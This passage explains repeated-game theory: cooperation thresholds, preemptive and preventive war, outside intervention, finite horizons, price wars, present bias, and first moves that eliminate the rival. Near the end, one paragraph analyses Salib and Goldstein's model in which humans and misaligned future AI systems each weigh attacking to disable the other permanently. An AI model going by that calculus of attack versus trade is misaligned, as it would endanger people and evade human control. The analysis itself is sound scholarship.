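For unequal groups, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition requires each group to do better under peace than by launching a surprise attack. The product of the two groups' gains from peace over a surprise attack must also exceed the product of their preemptive incentives. The preemptive incentives are multiplied because each group's fear gives the other more to be afraid of.

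Suppose two equal groups each do 4 points better from peace than from a surprise attack, and each has a preemptive incentive of 5. Peace fails because the product of their advantages from peace, 4 × 4 = 16, is less than the product of their preemptive incentives, 5 × 5 = 25. If one group then grows much stronger, its advantage from peace might fall to 2 while the weaker group's rises to 8, and their preemptive incentives might fall to 3 and 1. Peace is now possible because 2 × 8 = 16 is more than 3 × 1 = 3.

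The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that outsiders may do harm by trying to make two hostile groups equally strong, and that peace may be safest when one side is stronger but restrained. But they take both stocks of weapons as given, so they do not consider the danger that a group will attack before its rival becomes stronger.

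### Outside intervention

Peacekeepers who immediately stop a war remove the reason to start it. If they arrive late, they shorten the punishment for attacking, so with complete information any delayed intervention makes peace harder to sustain than a promise never to intervene.

With strategic risk, late intervention can still help by limiting what the victim of a surprise attack will suffer. In the running example, however, it does harm. Every later round of war is worth 1 to each side, regardless of who attacked first. If peacekeepers impose a settlement worth 2 per round to each side, every round of war it replaces gives the attacker an extra point without reducing either side's fear of being attacked first.

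Now suppose a surprise attack does lasting damage, leaving the victim with −2 in every later round instead of 1. Cutting a round short still gives the attacker an extra point, but it also removes a 3-point difference between being surprised and attacking at the same time. Fear falls by more than temptation rises, so promising to intervene helps.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel find intervention most useful when the victim of a first strike keeps falling further behind. If victims can recover and retaliate, the promise of intervention helps only if the peacekeepers will arrive early enough.

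### When aggression feeds on aggression

In all these examples, players who expect aggression become more aggressive themselves, but in other conflicts they become more careful. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and a driver who is sure the other won't swerve does better to swerve. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses which of these two reactions to expect.

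In one model, two players each hold part of a disputed territory. Either can send troops to claim more, at a cost only that player knows. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and in a fight the player who moved first has a better chance of winning. If both send troops, they fight and neither has that advantage.

A large first-mover advantage has two opposing effects. It makes holding back more dangerous against an aggressor, which leads players to meet aggression with aggression. But it also makes aggression more profitable against a player who holds back, as in chicken. Baliga and Sjöström show that the first effect is stronger if losing some land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Players then meet aggression with aggression when the first-mover advantage is large and war causes only small losses. In other cases, players in equal positions behave as in chicken.

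For instance, suppose a share of the territory is worth its square root, so half is worth about 0.71 and all of it 1. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, expecting an attack makes a side more inclined to attack only if moving first raises its chance of winning from 50% to more than about 79%. If war lowers each side's payoff by more than about 0.21, the game resembles chicken however large the first-mover advantage is.

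When expecting an attack makes players more likely to attack, aggression spreads through their beliefs about each other's costs. Some players have such low costs that they would send troops whatever the other player did. Those with slightly higher costs send troops because they might be facing one of these players, which in turn alarms players with still higher costs. The possibility of facing a player whose costs are too high to ever attack makes it safer to hold back.

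The result about wars that do little damage depends on the victim's option to concede. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if a surprise attack led automatically to war, as it does in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, each side's aggression could also make the other more aggressive when war is very damaging. So before applying either model to a real conflict, we need to know whether the victim of a first move could still avoid a fight by conceding.

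*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) compares players who choose at the same time with players who choose in turn. In the second case, Column sees Row's move before choosing but sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for an attack. If such mistakes are rare, moving in turn can make peace easier to sustain even when the first-strike advantage is large, because, as in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, Row can't gain from surprise.

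When an attacker gains a bonus of 10 and the victim loses the same amount, Row's willingness to cooperate depends on how likely Column is to be set on attacking. If both choose at the same time, Row is willing to cooperate only if that chance is at most 35%. If Row moves first and Column misreads a peaceful move 5% of the time, the limit rises to about 63%. A surprise attack is therefore most dangerous when the other side can't detect it in time to respond.

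### Does small noise describe real players?

The limits of 15 and 7.5 depend on a player at the stopping point giving the other an even chance of defecting. Real players may have better reasons than this to trust or distrust each other, such as a long shared history. We can check how much the even chance matters by finding the largest bonus at which Row would still cooperate, given other beliefs about Column:

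| Chance that Column plays grim trigger rather than always defecting | Tolerated bonus, no extra harm | Tolerated bonus, victim loses what the first mover gains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| 70% | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.7 |

The assumption hardly matters if the bonus doesn't harm the victim, unless Row is very suspicious. But if the victim loses as much as the first mover gains, the result depends heavily on what Row believes, so the figure of 7.5 is much less reliable than 15.

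There are also reasons to doubt that noise leads real players to an even chance. The argument in the example with a bonus of 15.5 takes dozens of steps, and few people would reason that far, although players might learn roughly the same stopping point from experience. Also, Baliga and Sjöström's model gives a single prediction only when players are *very* unsure of each other's costs, and it can have several equilibria when they are fairly certain.

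Risk dominance doesn't settle the matter on its own. Blonski and Spagnolo explain in *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (2015) that Harsanyi and Selten's full definition covers only finite games and doesn't extend directly to infinitely repeated ones. The paper therefore compares cooperation only with permanent defection, as in the small table of totals. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave priority to the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, which here would always be cooperation, but Harsanyi later reversed that priority.

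Even so, the threshold predicted cooperation well in a laboratory experiment reported in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011), which derives it from a set of axioms. But this success doesn't show that players reason about small errors. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) derives the same threshold from a different kind of behaviour, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise after any other round. People who behave this way could produce the same results without the chain of fears about defection.

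Evidence on whether fear itself drives defection is mixed. Gaechter, Lee and Sefton (2020), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, varied the payoffs of single-round games to separate the effects of temptation and risk. Temptation reduced cooperation the most, partly because it made people expect less cooperation from others. Risk had no significant effect. By contrast, *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* reports that a game's riskiness robustly influences people's choices.

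Neither result is a direct test of the repeated-game threshold, because in a single round defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. The finding about temptation does suggest, though, that a large bonus may cause fear even if it doesn't harm the victim, because each player can see how much the other would gain by defecting. A calculation that treats the bonus only as a temptation would leave out this effect.

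Players who can talk beforehand may also have less reason to fear defection. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a separate critical discount factor for such players, which leads to different predictions about cooperation. The risk-dominance threshold is therefore better suited to players who have to guess each other's intentions than to those who can discuss them.

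## When the horizon, the stakes or the discounting change

The break-even sum assumes that another round is always equally likely, that the bonus keeps its size until someone takes it, and that one discount factor, which both players know, applies throughout. If the bonus or the discounting changes, we can usually correct the sum by changing a number in it, but a known last round requires more than that.

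### A known last round

Suppose Row and Column know that they will play exactly 20 rounds, with a bonus of 6 and a discount factor of 0.9. An obvious way to adapt the sum is to count only the losses in the rounds that remain. If n more rounds follow the current one, losing 2 points in each has a present value of 18(1 − 0.9^n). This loss is about 8.4 when six rounds remain and about 7.4 when five remain, while the one-off gain from defecting is 8. By this count, both players should cooperate through round 14 and defect from round 15 on.

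But if both are going to defect from round 15 on, Row will get 1 in every later round whatever happens in round 14, so Row loses nothing by taking the bonus in round 14. Column can see this too, and both defect in round 14. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 13, and so on back to the first round.

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It normally starts from the last round, where both players defect because no later round remains. The adapted sum is wrong because it counts the loss of cooperation that would not have happened anyway.

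The average length of the game is therefore a poor predictor of whether cooperation survives. In a randomly ending game that lasts ten rounds on average, cooperation survives a bonus of up to 16, but if both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, it fails even without a bonus. The same reasoning can weaken cooperation in a randomly ending game if players think they can guess the last round.

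Backward induction needs the number of rounds to be common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible again.

### A small chance of a cooperative opponent

In experiments, people often cooperate for a while even when they know which round is the last. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) ask whether self-interested players could have good reason to do so. In their main model, Column thinks there is a small chance that Row can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff. The model has no discounting.

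If Row defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, Column learns that Row is an ordinary player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. Row therefore gains once by defecting but loses any future benefit from Column's belief that Row might be a tit-for-tat player.

Column can cooperate until Row defects, and then defect for good. At worst, Column gets the sucker's payoff once. If Row really is a tit-for-tat player, both cooperate in all the remaining rounds. When many rounds remain, even a small chance of this is worth the risk. Column's willingness to cooperate makes a reputation for playing tit-for-tat valuable to an ordinary Row, who imitates tit-for-tat until near the end, much as Sobel's false friend imitates a real one.

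Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on the chance of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game. In the running example without a bonus, if that chance is 10%, Row is sure to play tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If it is 1%, the threshold is 602 rounds. If we leave out equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, nobody defects until about that point.

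These limits are loose. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even if Column is certain the other player is playing tit-for-tat, though Column would then defect only in the last round.

Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row may then keep playing tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column does well to act deceived. Kreps and colleagues extend this to longer chains of beliefs about beliefs. Cooperation lasts until near the end of the game unless it is common knowledge that Row is an ordinary player.

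The result depends on what kind of opponent the players think they might face. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is defecting in every round. If only one player has this doubt about the other, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium.

A large first-mover bonus also changes the result. Kreps and colleagues assume that cheating a cooperator once and then suffering one retaliation yields a lower total payoff than two rounds of cooperation. In the running example, this holds only if the bonus is below 1. If the bonus is larger, Column does better by raiding Row, even if Row is certain to play tit-for-tat.

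A small chance of facing a *grim-trigger* player would still deter Column from defecting. Suppose the bonus is 10 and the chance that Row plays grim trigger is 10%. Compared with mutual defection, a player gains 14 points by defecting on a cooperator, gains 2 in each round of cooperation, and loses 1 by being cheated. With n rounds left, cooperating until Row defects is worth at least 0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 1 to Column, which is more than 14 when n is at least 75. Column therefore cooperates while at least 75 rounds remain. Row can count on this and gains by waiting, because the bonus will still be available a round later, so Row also cooperates until about that point.

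This calculation adds up payoffs without discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation in all later rounds is worth at most 18 points more than mutual defection, however many rounds remain. A 10% chance of that benefit is worth at most 1.8 points, far less than the one-off gain of 12, so a small chance of facing a grim-trigger player no longer guarantees cooperation, even in a long game.

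### When defection starts in experiments

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. In their ten-round games, the first defection came on average in round 1.5 of people's first game and in round 5.5 of their last. If people were learning to use backward induction, we would expect defection to start earlier with experience, as other experiments found.

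Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain the conflict. They reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which people played 20 or 30 games, each against a randomly chosen partner. Each game lasted four or eight rounds. Compared with the "easy" payoffs, the "difficult" ones paid more for defecting on a cooperator and less for cooperating with a defector.

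Many beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of round 6, for example, cooperates through round 5 unless the other player defects, and defects from round 6 on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last.

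Learning to play this way removes stray early defections, which can make the average first defection later. But the best reply to a player with a threshold of round 6 is a threshold of round 5, which pushes defection earlier. Among pairs that got past the first round in the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games played. Because the two effects oppose each other, the average round of first defection can move in either direction.

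The table gives cooperation rates in the new experiment for games 1–15 and games 16–30. The second column shows how likely the other player must be to use grim trigger, rather than always defect, for grim trigger to be as good as always defecting.

| Game | Chance needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
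| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating in either of the two middle games would be worthwhile at the same minimum chance that the other player cooperates. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between these games, although one was twice as long as the other. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games because cooperation is worth more there, rather than because they find it harder to reason back through more rounds.

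So a sum of remaining losses can help predict how people start a finite game, even though it fails as a test of equilibrium. For ten undiscounted rounds of the running example, the same calculation gives a required probability of 1/(17 − B), which is 6% without a bonus, 14% with a bonus of 10 and 50% with a bonus of 15.

Cooperation can unravel very slowly. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each person learned, then used those estimates to simulate many more games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after 1,000 games, though still declining. In the other three games it soon fell below 10%. When they gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found a similar pattern in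 evolutionary simulations, where cooperation could flourish for long periods before eventually dying out.

The results only partly support the theory of Kreps and colleagues. Some people were more willing to cooperate than others, as the theory requires, but removing the most cooperative people from the simulations had a limited effect. People's beliefs also changed a good deal from game to game, which the theory does not describe.

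None of these experiments had a one-off bonus. Adding one would probably speed up the unravelling. Suppose Row is sure that Column will cooperate in this round but unsure about the next. By waiting one round, Row gains an extra round of cooperation but risks missing the chance to defect first. Without discounting, Row does better by waiting only if the chance that Column defects in the next round is below 2/(4 + B). This threshold is 50% without a bonus but only 14% with a bonus of 10, so a player who expects the other to defect first even occasionally has reason to defect early.

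### A bonus that comes and goes

The temptation to defect may also vary from round to round. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement while demand rises and falls. All the firms see current demand before setting their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round, and competition then removes all profits for good.

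A firm is most tempted to undercut in a boom, because the gain from undercutting rises with current demand. The later loss depends on expected future demand, which in this model is independent of current demand.

For example, suppose two firms share the market and a price war would cost each of them future profits worth 10 today. In a normal round, each earns 8 at the monopoly price and could earn almost 16 by undercutting. The gain of 8 is less than the loss of 10, so both keep the monopoly price. In a boom, each would earn 14 at the monopoly price and could gain another 14 by undercutting. The firms can keep cooperating only by lowering the price until each earns 10, so prices fall in a boom even though nobody has cheated. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, price wars follow weak demand.

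Players in a prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so they can't lower the stakes a little. Suppose each round has a one in ten chance of offering a bonus of 20, the other rounds offer none, and both players see which kind of round it is before they move. In a round with the bonus, a player gains 22 by defecting on a cooperator, while losing cooperation forever reduces later payoffs by at most 18, so cooperation fails in those rounds.

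Cooperation can survive in the other rounds if both players defect whenever the bonus is 20 and neither punishes the other for it. Nobody collects the bonus in those rounds. A player who defects in an ordinary round gains 2 points once but then loses 2 points in nine-tenths of the later rounds, a loss worth 16.2 points today, so cooperation in ordinary rounds is safe by a wide margin.

If the players did not excuse defection in exceptional rounds, the first such round would end cooperation permanently. Play from an ordinary round onward would be worth about 20.5 to each player, compared with 28.2 when they excuse it. The players could do better still by tossing a coin in each exceptional round to decide who takes the bonus while the other cooperates. They would average 12.5 points each in those rounds instead of 1.

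Excusing defection in the exceptional round matters even more when the players know its date in advance. If both know that cooperation will end for good in round 10, that round is in effect a known last round, and cooperation unravels backward from there. If they excuse defection in round 10, a player who defects in round 9 still loses the cooperation that would have resumed in round 11, again worth 16.2.

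An earlier version of the model, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), includes a similar case, in which firms can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive one. They know that the monopoly price can't last when demand is high, so they expect each other to compete in those rounds, and they do. Their profits are lower than when they can fine-tune the price, so the threat of losing those profits is weaker and the firms can cooperate in fewer rounds.

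Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which came when demand was high. They also looked at cement, because an earlier writer had singled out its cartel for breaking up repeatedly in recessions. To their surprise, cement prices moved strongly against the business cycle.

*Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* finds mixed evidence in prices and profit margins across manufacturing industries. The largest price falls in concentrated industries show little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. However, prices moved against the business cycle more in high-margin industries than in others, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

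Retail petrol allows a closer test, because sellers can partly foresee changes in demand and wholesale costs. If fear of losing future profits keeps margins up, margins should be higher when sellers expect the next month to be more profitable, regardless of current conditions. Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, tested this with 72 months of data from 43 cities. After they controlled for current demand and cost, margins rose with the next month's expected demand and fell with its expected cost.

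In a working-paper version that covered 59 cities, Borenstein and Shepard (1993) estimated that current margins are about 3.7% higher when the next month's expected demand is 10% higher, and about 3.7% lower when the next month's wholesale price is 10% higher. The 1996 paper rules out inventories and customer loyalty as explanations. The evidence for cooperation is still indirect, because it comes from the pattern of margins, not from any observed agreement or punishment.

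### Stakes that grow or shrink

If a relationship becomes more valuable over time, a defector has more to lose later. Suppose all the ordinary payoffs grow by 5% per round. The next round's loss is then 2.1 points instead of 2, and the one after that is about 2.2. Each loss is worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the one before when valued today. We can therefore keep the formula for later losses and replace δ with δ times the growth factor:

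| Change in stakes per round | δ × growth factor | Later losses, valued today | Tolerated bonus now |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 0.855 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| None | 0.9 | 18 | 16 |
| +5% | 0.945 | 34.4 | 32.4 |
| +10% | 0.99 | 198 | 196 |

With growth of about 11.1%, the product reaches 1. Every later loss is then worth 2 points today, however far off, so the total loss has no limit. Taken literally, no bonus could make defection worthwhile.

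That conclusion holds only if the growth never stops. Even at 10% growth, about half of the 198 points come from losses more than 69 rounds away. If the growth stopped after 20 rounds, the tolerated bonus would be about 49 instead of 196. A player who expects the growth to last longer than it does can therefore badly overestimate how safe the relationship is from defection.

If the bonus grows at the same rate as the other payoffs, the test has the same result in every round. A bonus that grows faster can undermine cooperation. Suppose it starts at 5 and grows by 10% per round while the other payoffs stay the same. It passes 16 after 13 rounds, and from then on neither player can trust the other to leave it alone. If both foresee this, cooperation unravels from that round back to the first, although a constant bonus of 5 would be harmless. To avoid this, they could agree in advance that one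 of them will take the bonus and the other will forgive it.

Players may not know how the stakes will change. *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (2026) studies relationships in which nobody knows which game comes next, and strategies that remain an equilibrium whatever sequence of games follows. In the running example, suppose the players know only that they will each lose at least 1 point in every later round if cooperation ends, and that no later temptation will exceed today's. The later losses are then worth at least 9, so cooperation remains an equilibrium under any such sequence if the bonus is at most 7.

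### Players who favour the present

With an ordinary discount factor δ, a player values each round at the same fraction of the round before it. People with a *present bias* put extra weight on the current round. Economists often model this by multiplying the value of every later round by a second number, β, between 0 and 1. The weights are then 1, βδ, βδ², and so on. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a point is worth 1 now, 0.45 in the next round and 0.405 in the round after that.

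Later losses shrink by the factor β while the one-off gain stays the same, so

tolerated bonus = βδL / (1 − δ) − (T − R).

At β = 0.5 the later losses are worth 9 instead of 18, and the tolerated bonus is 7 instead of 16.

A present-biased player may plan to resist a bonus and then take it. Suppose Row knows that a bonus of 10 will be available in the next round only. In the current round, Row values the gain of 12 from defecting at 5.4 and the losses that would follow at 8.1, so Row plans to turn the bonus down. When the next round arrives, Row values the gain at the full 12 and the losses at 9, and defects. The same happens with any bonus between 7 and 16. Row would do well to put up a deposit beforehand that is forfeited immediately if Row defects. A deposit of 3 points is just enough here.

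This conflict between present and future intentions makes equilibrium harder to define. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, treat each player as a series of selves, one for each round. Their Strotz–Pollak equilibrium is weaker than the usual kind, requiring only that no self gains by changing its own move alone. In one of their examples, a player would like her next self to cooperate, but that self prefers to defect.

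Chade and colleagues show that players can avoid such conflicts, and still sustain every outcome they otherwise could, by responding to each deviation with the deviator's worst equilibrium, as in Abreu's penal codes. A player who doesn't want to defect now then won't want to plan a later defection either. Grim trigger already uses this punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, so the formula for the tolerated bonus holds.

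They also combine the two weights, β and δ, into a single effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). For β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, this is about 0.82. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation if the usual break-even value, G/(G + L), is at most 0.82.

This shortcut works only if the loss is the same in every later round. With five rounds of mutual defection as the punishment, the true tolerated bonus is about 1.7, but an ordinary discount factor of 0.82 would give 3.7. The two differ because the present-biased player cares less about the next few rounds than a player with the 0.82 factor would, and more about distant ones.

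Greater patience doesn't always help players sustain more outcomes. In some games, the harshest punishment starts with a painful round and then improves, so a player who cares more about the future may be less deterred by it. Chade and colleagues show that in the prisoner's dilemma, where the harshest punishment is 1 point in every round, a higher β or δ never reduces what the players can sustain. Bernergård's *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* extends the general theorems about patient players to players with present bias.

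Patience may also depend on how well a player is doing. *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* (Kochov and Song, 2020) shows that if players become less patient when they do better, taking turns at defecting can be better for both than steady cooperation. Suppose there is no bonus and a player's discount factor is 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.88 after exploiting the other and 0.96 after being exploited. Steady cooperation is worth 30 to each player. Taking turns is worth about 32.2 to the player who exploits first and 30.9 to the other, because each gets the 5 points when the other is more willing to wait.

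### When players do not know the discount factor

The break-even test assumes that the players know each other's discount factors. Maor and Solan showed that doubts about these factors can stop even patient players from cooperating.

The players don't need to know the exact discount factors, however. With a bonus of 6, grim trigger is an equilibrium when both factors are at or above the threshold of 0.8, so common knowledge that neither is below 0.8 is enough.

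*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies Blackwell equilibria, which hold at all discount factors above some level, even if the players' discount factors differ. So we only need to know that the players are patient enough. This is useful when nobody can say exactly how long a relationship will last. It also helps when the players are countries or firms, whose members may differ in patience, because all sufficiently patient members will agree that the strategy is right.

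If players see each other's moves clearly, they lose little by insisting on this, and the folk theorem still holds in the prisoner's dilemma. But they can't randomise between cooperating and defecting. A player randomises only if both moves are equally good, and with a threat of later losses this can usually be true at only one exact discount factor. For the two moves to be equally good over a whole range of discount factors, their payoffs would have to match in every round, including the current one. That is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round.

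Requiring strategies to work for a range of discount factors matters when players see each other's moves poorly. Suppose each player gets a private signal of the other's move, and the errors in the two signals are independent. Column is supposed to cooperate for certain, but Row receives a signal that Column defected. If Row believes Column is following the strategy, Row must conclude that the signal is wrong. Punishing Column would then make sense only if Row were exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing. Other equilibria in the literature create this indifference by adjusting later play to the exact discount factor. Strategies that have to work for a range of discount factors can't do this, and the only equilibrium left in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

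When players see each other's moves, the size of the first-mover bonus determines how much they must know about each other's patience. Any bonus passes the Blackwell test, because some discount factor below 1 is always high enough. But with a bonus of 196, both players must be sure that neither discount factor is below 0.99. Few people could be that sure of a partner's patience, or of how long the relationship will last.

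## When the first move changes the later game

In the model, a player collects the first-mover bonus once, and both players then return to the ordinary payoffs. But many first moves also change the later payoffs. A shop that cuts its prices first may keep the customers it wins, and an army that seizes a mountain pass can use it in every later battle. The defector is then in a stronger position when the other side retaliates, and if the first move destroys the other side, there may be no retaliation.

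### An advantage that lasts

Suppose that by defecting first Row gets A extra points in every later round, instead of a one-off bonus. Column plays grim trigger, so both defect from the next round on, and Row gets P + A in each of those rounds. Row's total from defecting is

T + δ(P + A) / (1 − δ),

compared with R/(1 − δ) from cooperating. Row still gains T − R at once, but now loses only L − A in each later round. Defecting therefore pays when δ is below

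δ* = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (L − A)).

In the running example this gives:

| Lasting advantage A | Row's payoff in each later round | Loss in each later round | Break-even δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 2 or more | 3 or more | none | no value below 1 |

At A = 2, Row gets 3 in every round of the supposed punishment, the same as from cooperation, and also keeps the 2 points gained in the first round. Cooperation therefore fails at every discount factor.

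Patience protects cooperation against a one-off bonus because the later losses count for more while the bonus stays the same size. But a more patient player also places more value on a lasting advantage, because it too comes in later rounds. At δ = 0.9, cooperation survives an advantage of up to about 1.78 points per round. This has a present value of 16 points, equal to the largest one-off bonus that cooperation survives. Raising δ to 0.99 raises the limit on the bonus to 196 points, but the limit on the advantage to only 1.98 points per round.

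When A is above 2, greater patience increases the gain from defecting first. With an advantage of 2.5, defecting first beats steady cooperation by 6.5 points at δ = 0.9 and by 51.5 points at δ = 0.99. If Row's advantage comes at Column's expense, fear of being the victim lowers the limit on the advantage further. At δ = 0.9, the condition for strategic risk allows an advantage of only about 0.83.

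A harsher threat does not help if Row keeps the advantage whatever Column does, because Row can then get at least 1 + A in every round by defecting. To push Row below that, Column would have to take the advantage away, for example by winning back the customers or the mountain pass.

If the advantage wears off, it works like a large one-time bonus, and patience again helps sustain cooperation. An advantage of 3 points per round for ten rounds is worth about 17.6 at δ = 0.9, just too much for cooperation to survive. At δ = 0.95 it is worth about 22.9, well below the maximum bonus of 36 that cooperation can withstand. Whether cooperation survives can therefore depend on whether an early lead is permanent, which may be hard to judge in advance.

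A first move can bring a lasting advantage, A, as well as a bonus. The threshold discount factor is then G/(G + L − A), where G includes the bonus. With A = 1, the largest bonus at which cooperation holds at δ = 0.9 falls from 16 to 7, the same drop as when a defector could replace half of what the others withdrew.

### When nobody remains to punish

In the extreme case, Row's first move eliminates Column. Column then cannot carry out any strategy it had planned, whether grim trigger, tit-for-tat or penance. Unless outsiders step in, Row's later payoffs depend only on what Row can get alone.

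Let M be Row's payoff per round as the sole survivor. Row loses R − M per round, so the threshold in the running example is 2/(5 − M). If M is 1, elimination is worth the same to Row as permanent mutual defection, and the threshold is 0.5. If Row gets nothing without a partner, the threshold falls to 0.4, and cooperation is slightly safer than under grim trigger. But if Row can get 3 or more alone, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Elimination is therefore more tempting when the victim owns something Row can take over than when the victim's value lies in what it does for Row.

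Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this kind of game to humans and future AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Each side can attack or ignore the other, with payoffs of 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0, or 1,000 times those in the running example. An attack aims to disable the other side permanently and ends the game, and both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that the two sides can trade instead. Each trade brings each side 3 points, so they conclude that trade beats attacking after 1,667 trades, when the total passes 5,000. They ignore discounting, writing that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. However, with a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ) to each side. Attacking gains 4,997 once and loses 3 in each later round, so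 the break-even discount factor is 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, and attacking is better no matter how many trades could follow. The required patience may be realistic if the sides trade every day, but they must also expect the relationship to last at least 1,667 more trades on average, or about four and a half years. And if an attacker could draw 3 points or more per round from what it seized, instead of a single 5,000, trade would not deter an attack at any discount factor. Even when the discount factor is high enough to sustain trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

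Real attacks can also fail. Suppose Row and Column share 6 points per round equally, and an attack starts a war that Row wins with probability p. The war permanently reduces the points available each round by a fraction d, the winner keeps the rest forever, and the loser gets nothing. Attacking is worth 6p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to Row, and peace is worth 3/(1 − δ). The discount factor cancels out when we compare the two, because victory and defeat are both permanent. If war destroys a fifth of the total, Row gains by attacking whenever its chance of winning is above 62.5%, however patient it is.

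### Why the two sides cannot simply settle

If Row's chance of winning is 70%, war is worth 3.36 points per round to Row and 1.44 to Column. Both would do better by dividing the 6 points peacefully, with 4 for Row and 2 for Column. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to find such a bargain. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Another is that the sides may be unable to commit to the bargain, which can lead to war even if they know everything about each other.

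In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide a resource worth 1 per round. In each round, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war gets the whole resource forever, and each state pays a one-time cost c. After the first round, the rising state's chance of winning increases permanently from p₁ to p₂.

To test this model in the laboratory, Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) sets the rising state's chance of winning to go from 30% to 70%, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. Suppose the discount factor is 0.7. From the second round on, the rising state offers the declining state 0.24 per round, just enough to prevent a war. In the first round it can offer at most the whole resource. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.56 to the declining state, so it fights at once, which is worth 2.13.

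Both states would prefer a lasting deal in which the declining state gets two thirds of the resource in every round to an immediate war. The deal would be worth 2.22 to the declining state and 1.11 to the rising one, which can expect only 0.8 from an immediate war. But once its chance of winning goes up, the rising state can expect 2.13 from a war and will demand more than a third. The declining state foresees this, so it doesn't believe the rising state's promise to keep to the deal.

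In general, the declining state fights in the first round if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With Tingley's numbers, this happens when δ is above 0.5. In the running example without a bonus, cooperation is possible when δ is at least 0.5. The same patience that allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore leads to war in Fearon's model. This is because the declining state suffers in later rounds if it keeps the peace, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma suffers later for defecting.

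Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), derives a more general test. Each side can secure some minimum payoff by fighting. The *bargaining surplus* is the total minus both minimums, so it equals what war would waste. War is certain if the rising side's minimum in the next round, discounted to the present, exceeds its current minimum by more than the surplus. In Tingley's example with δ = 0.7, the rising state can secure 0.8 by fighting now and 2.13 by fighting in the next round, which is worth 1.49 today. The increase of 0.69 is larger than the surplus of 0.4.

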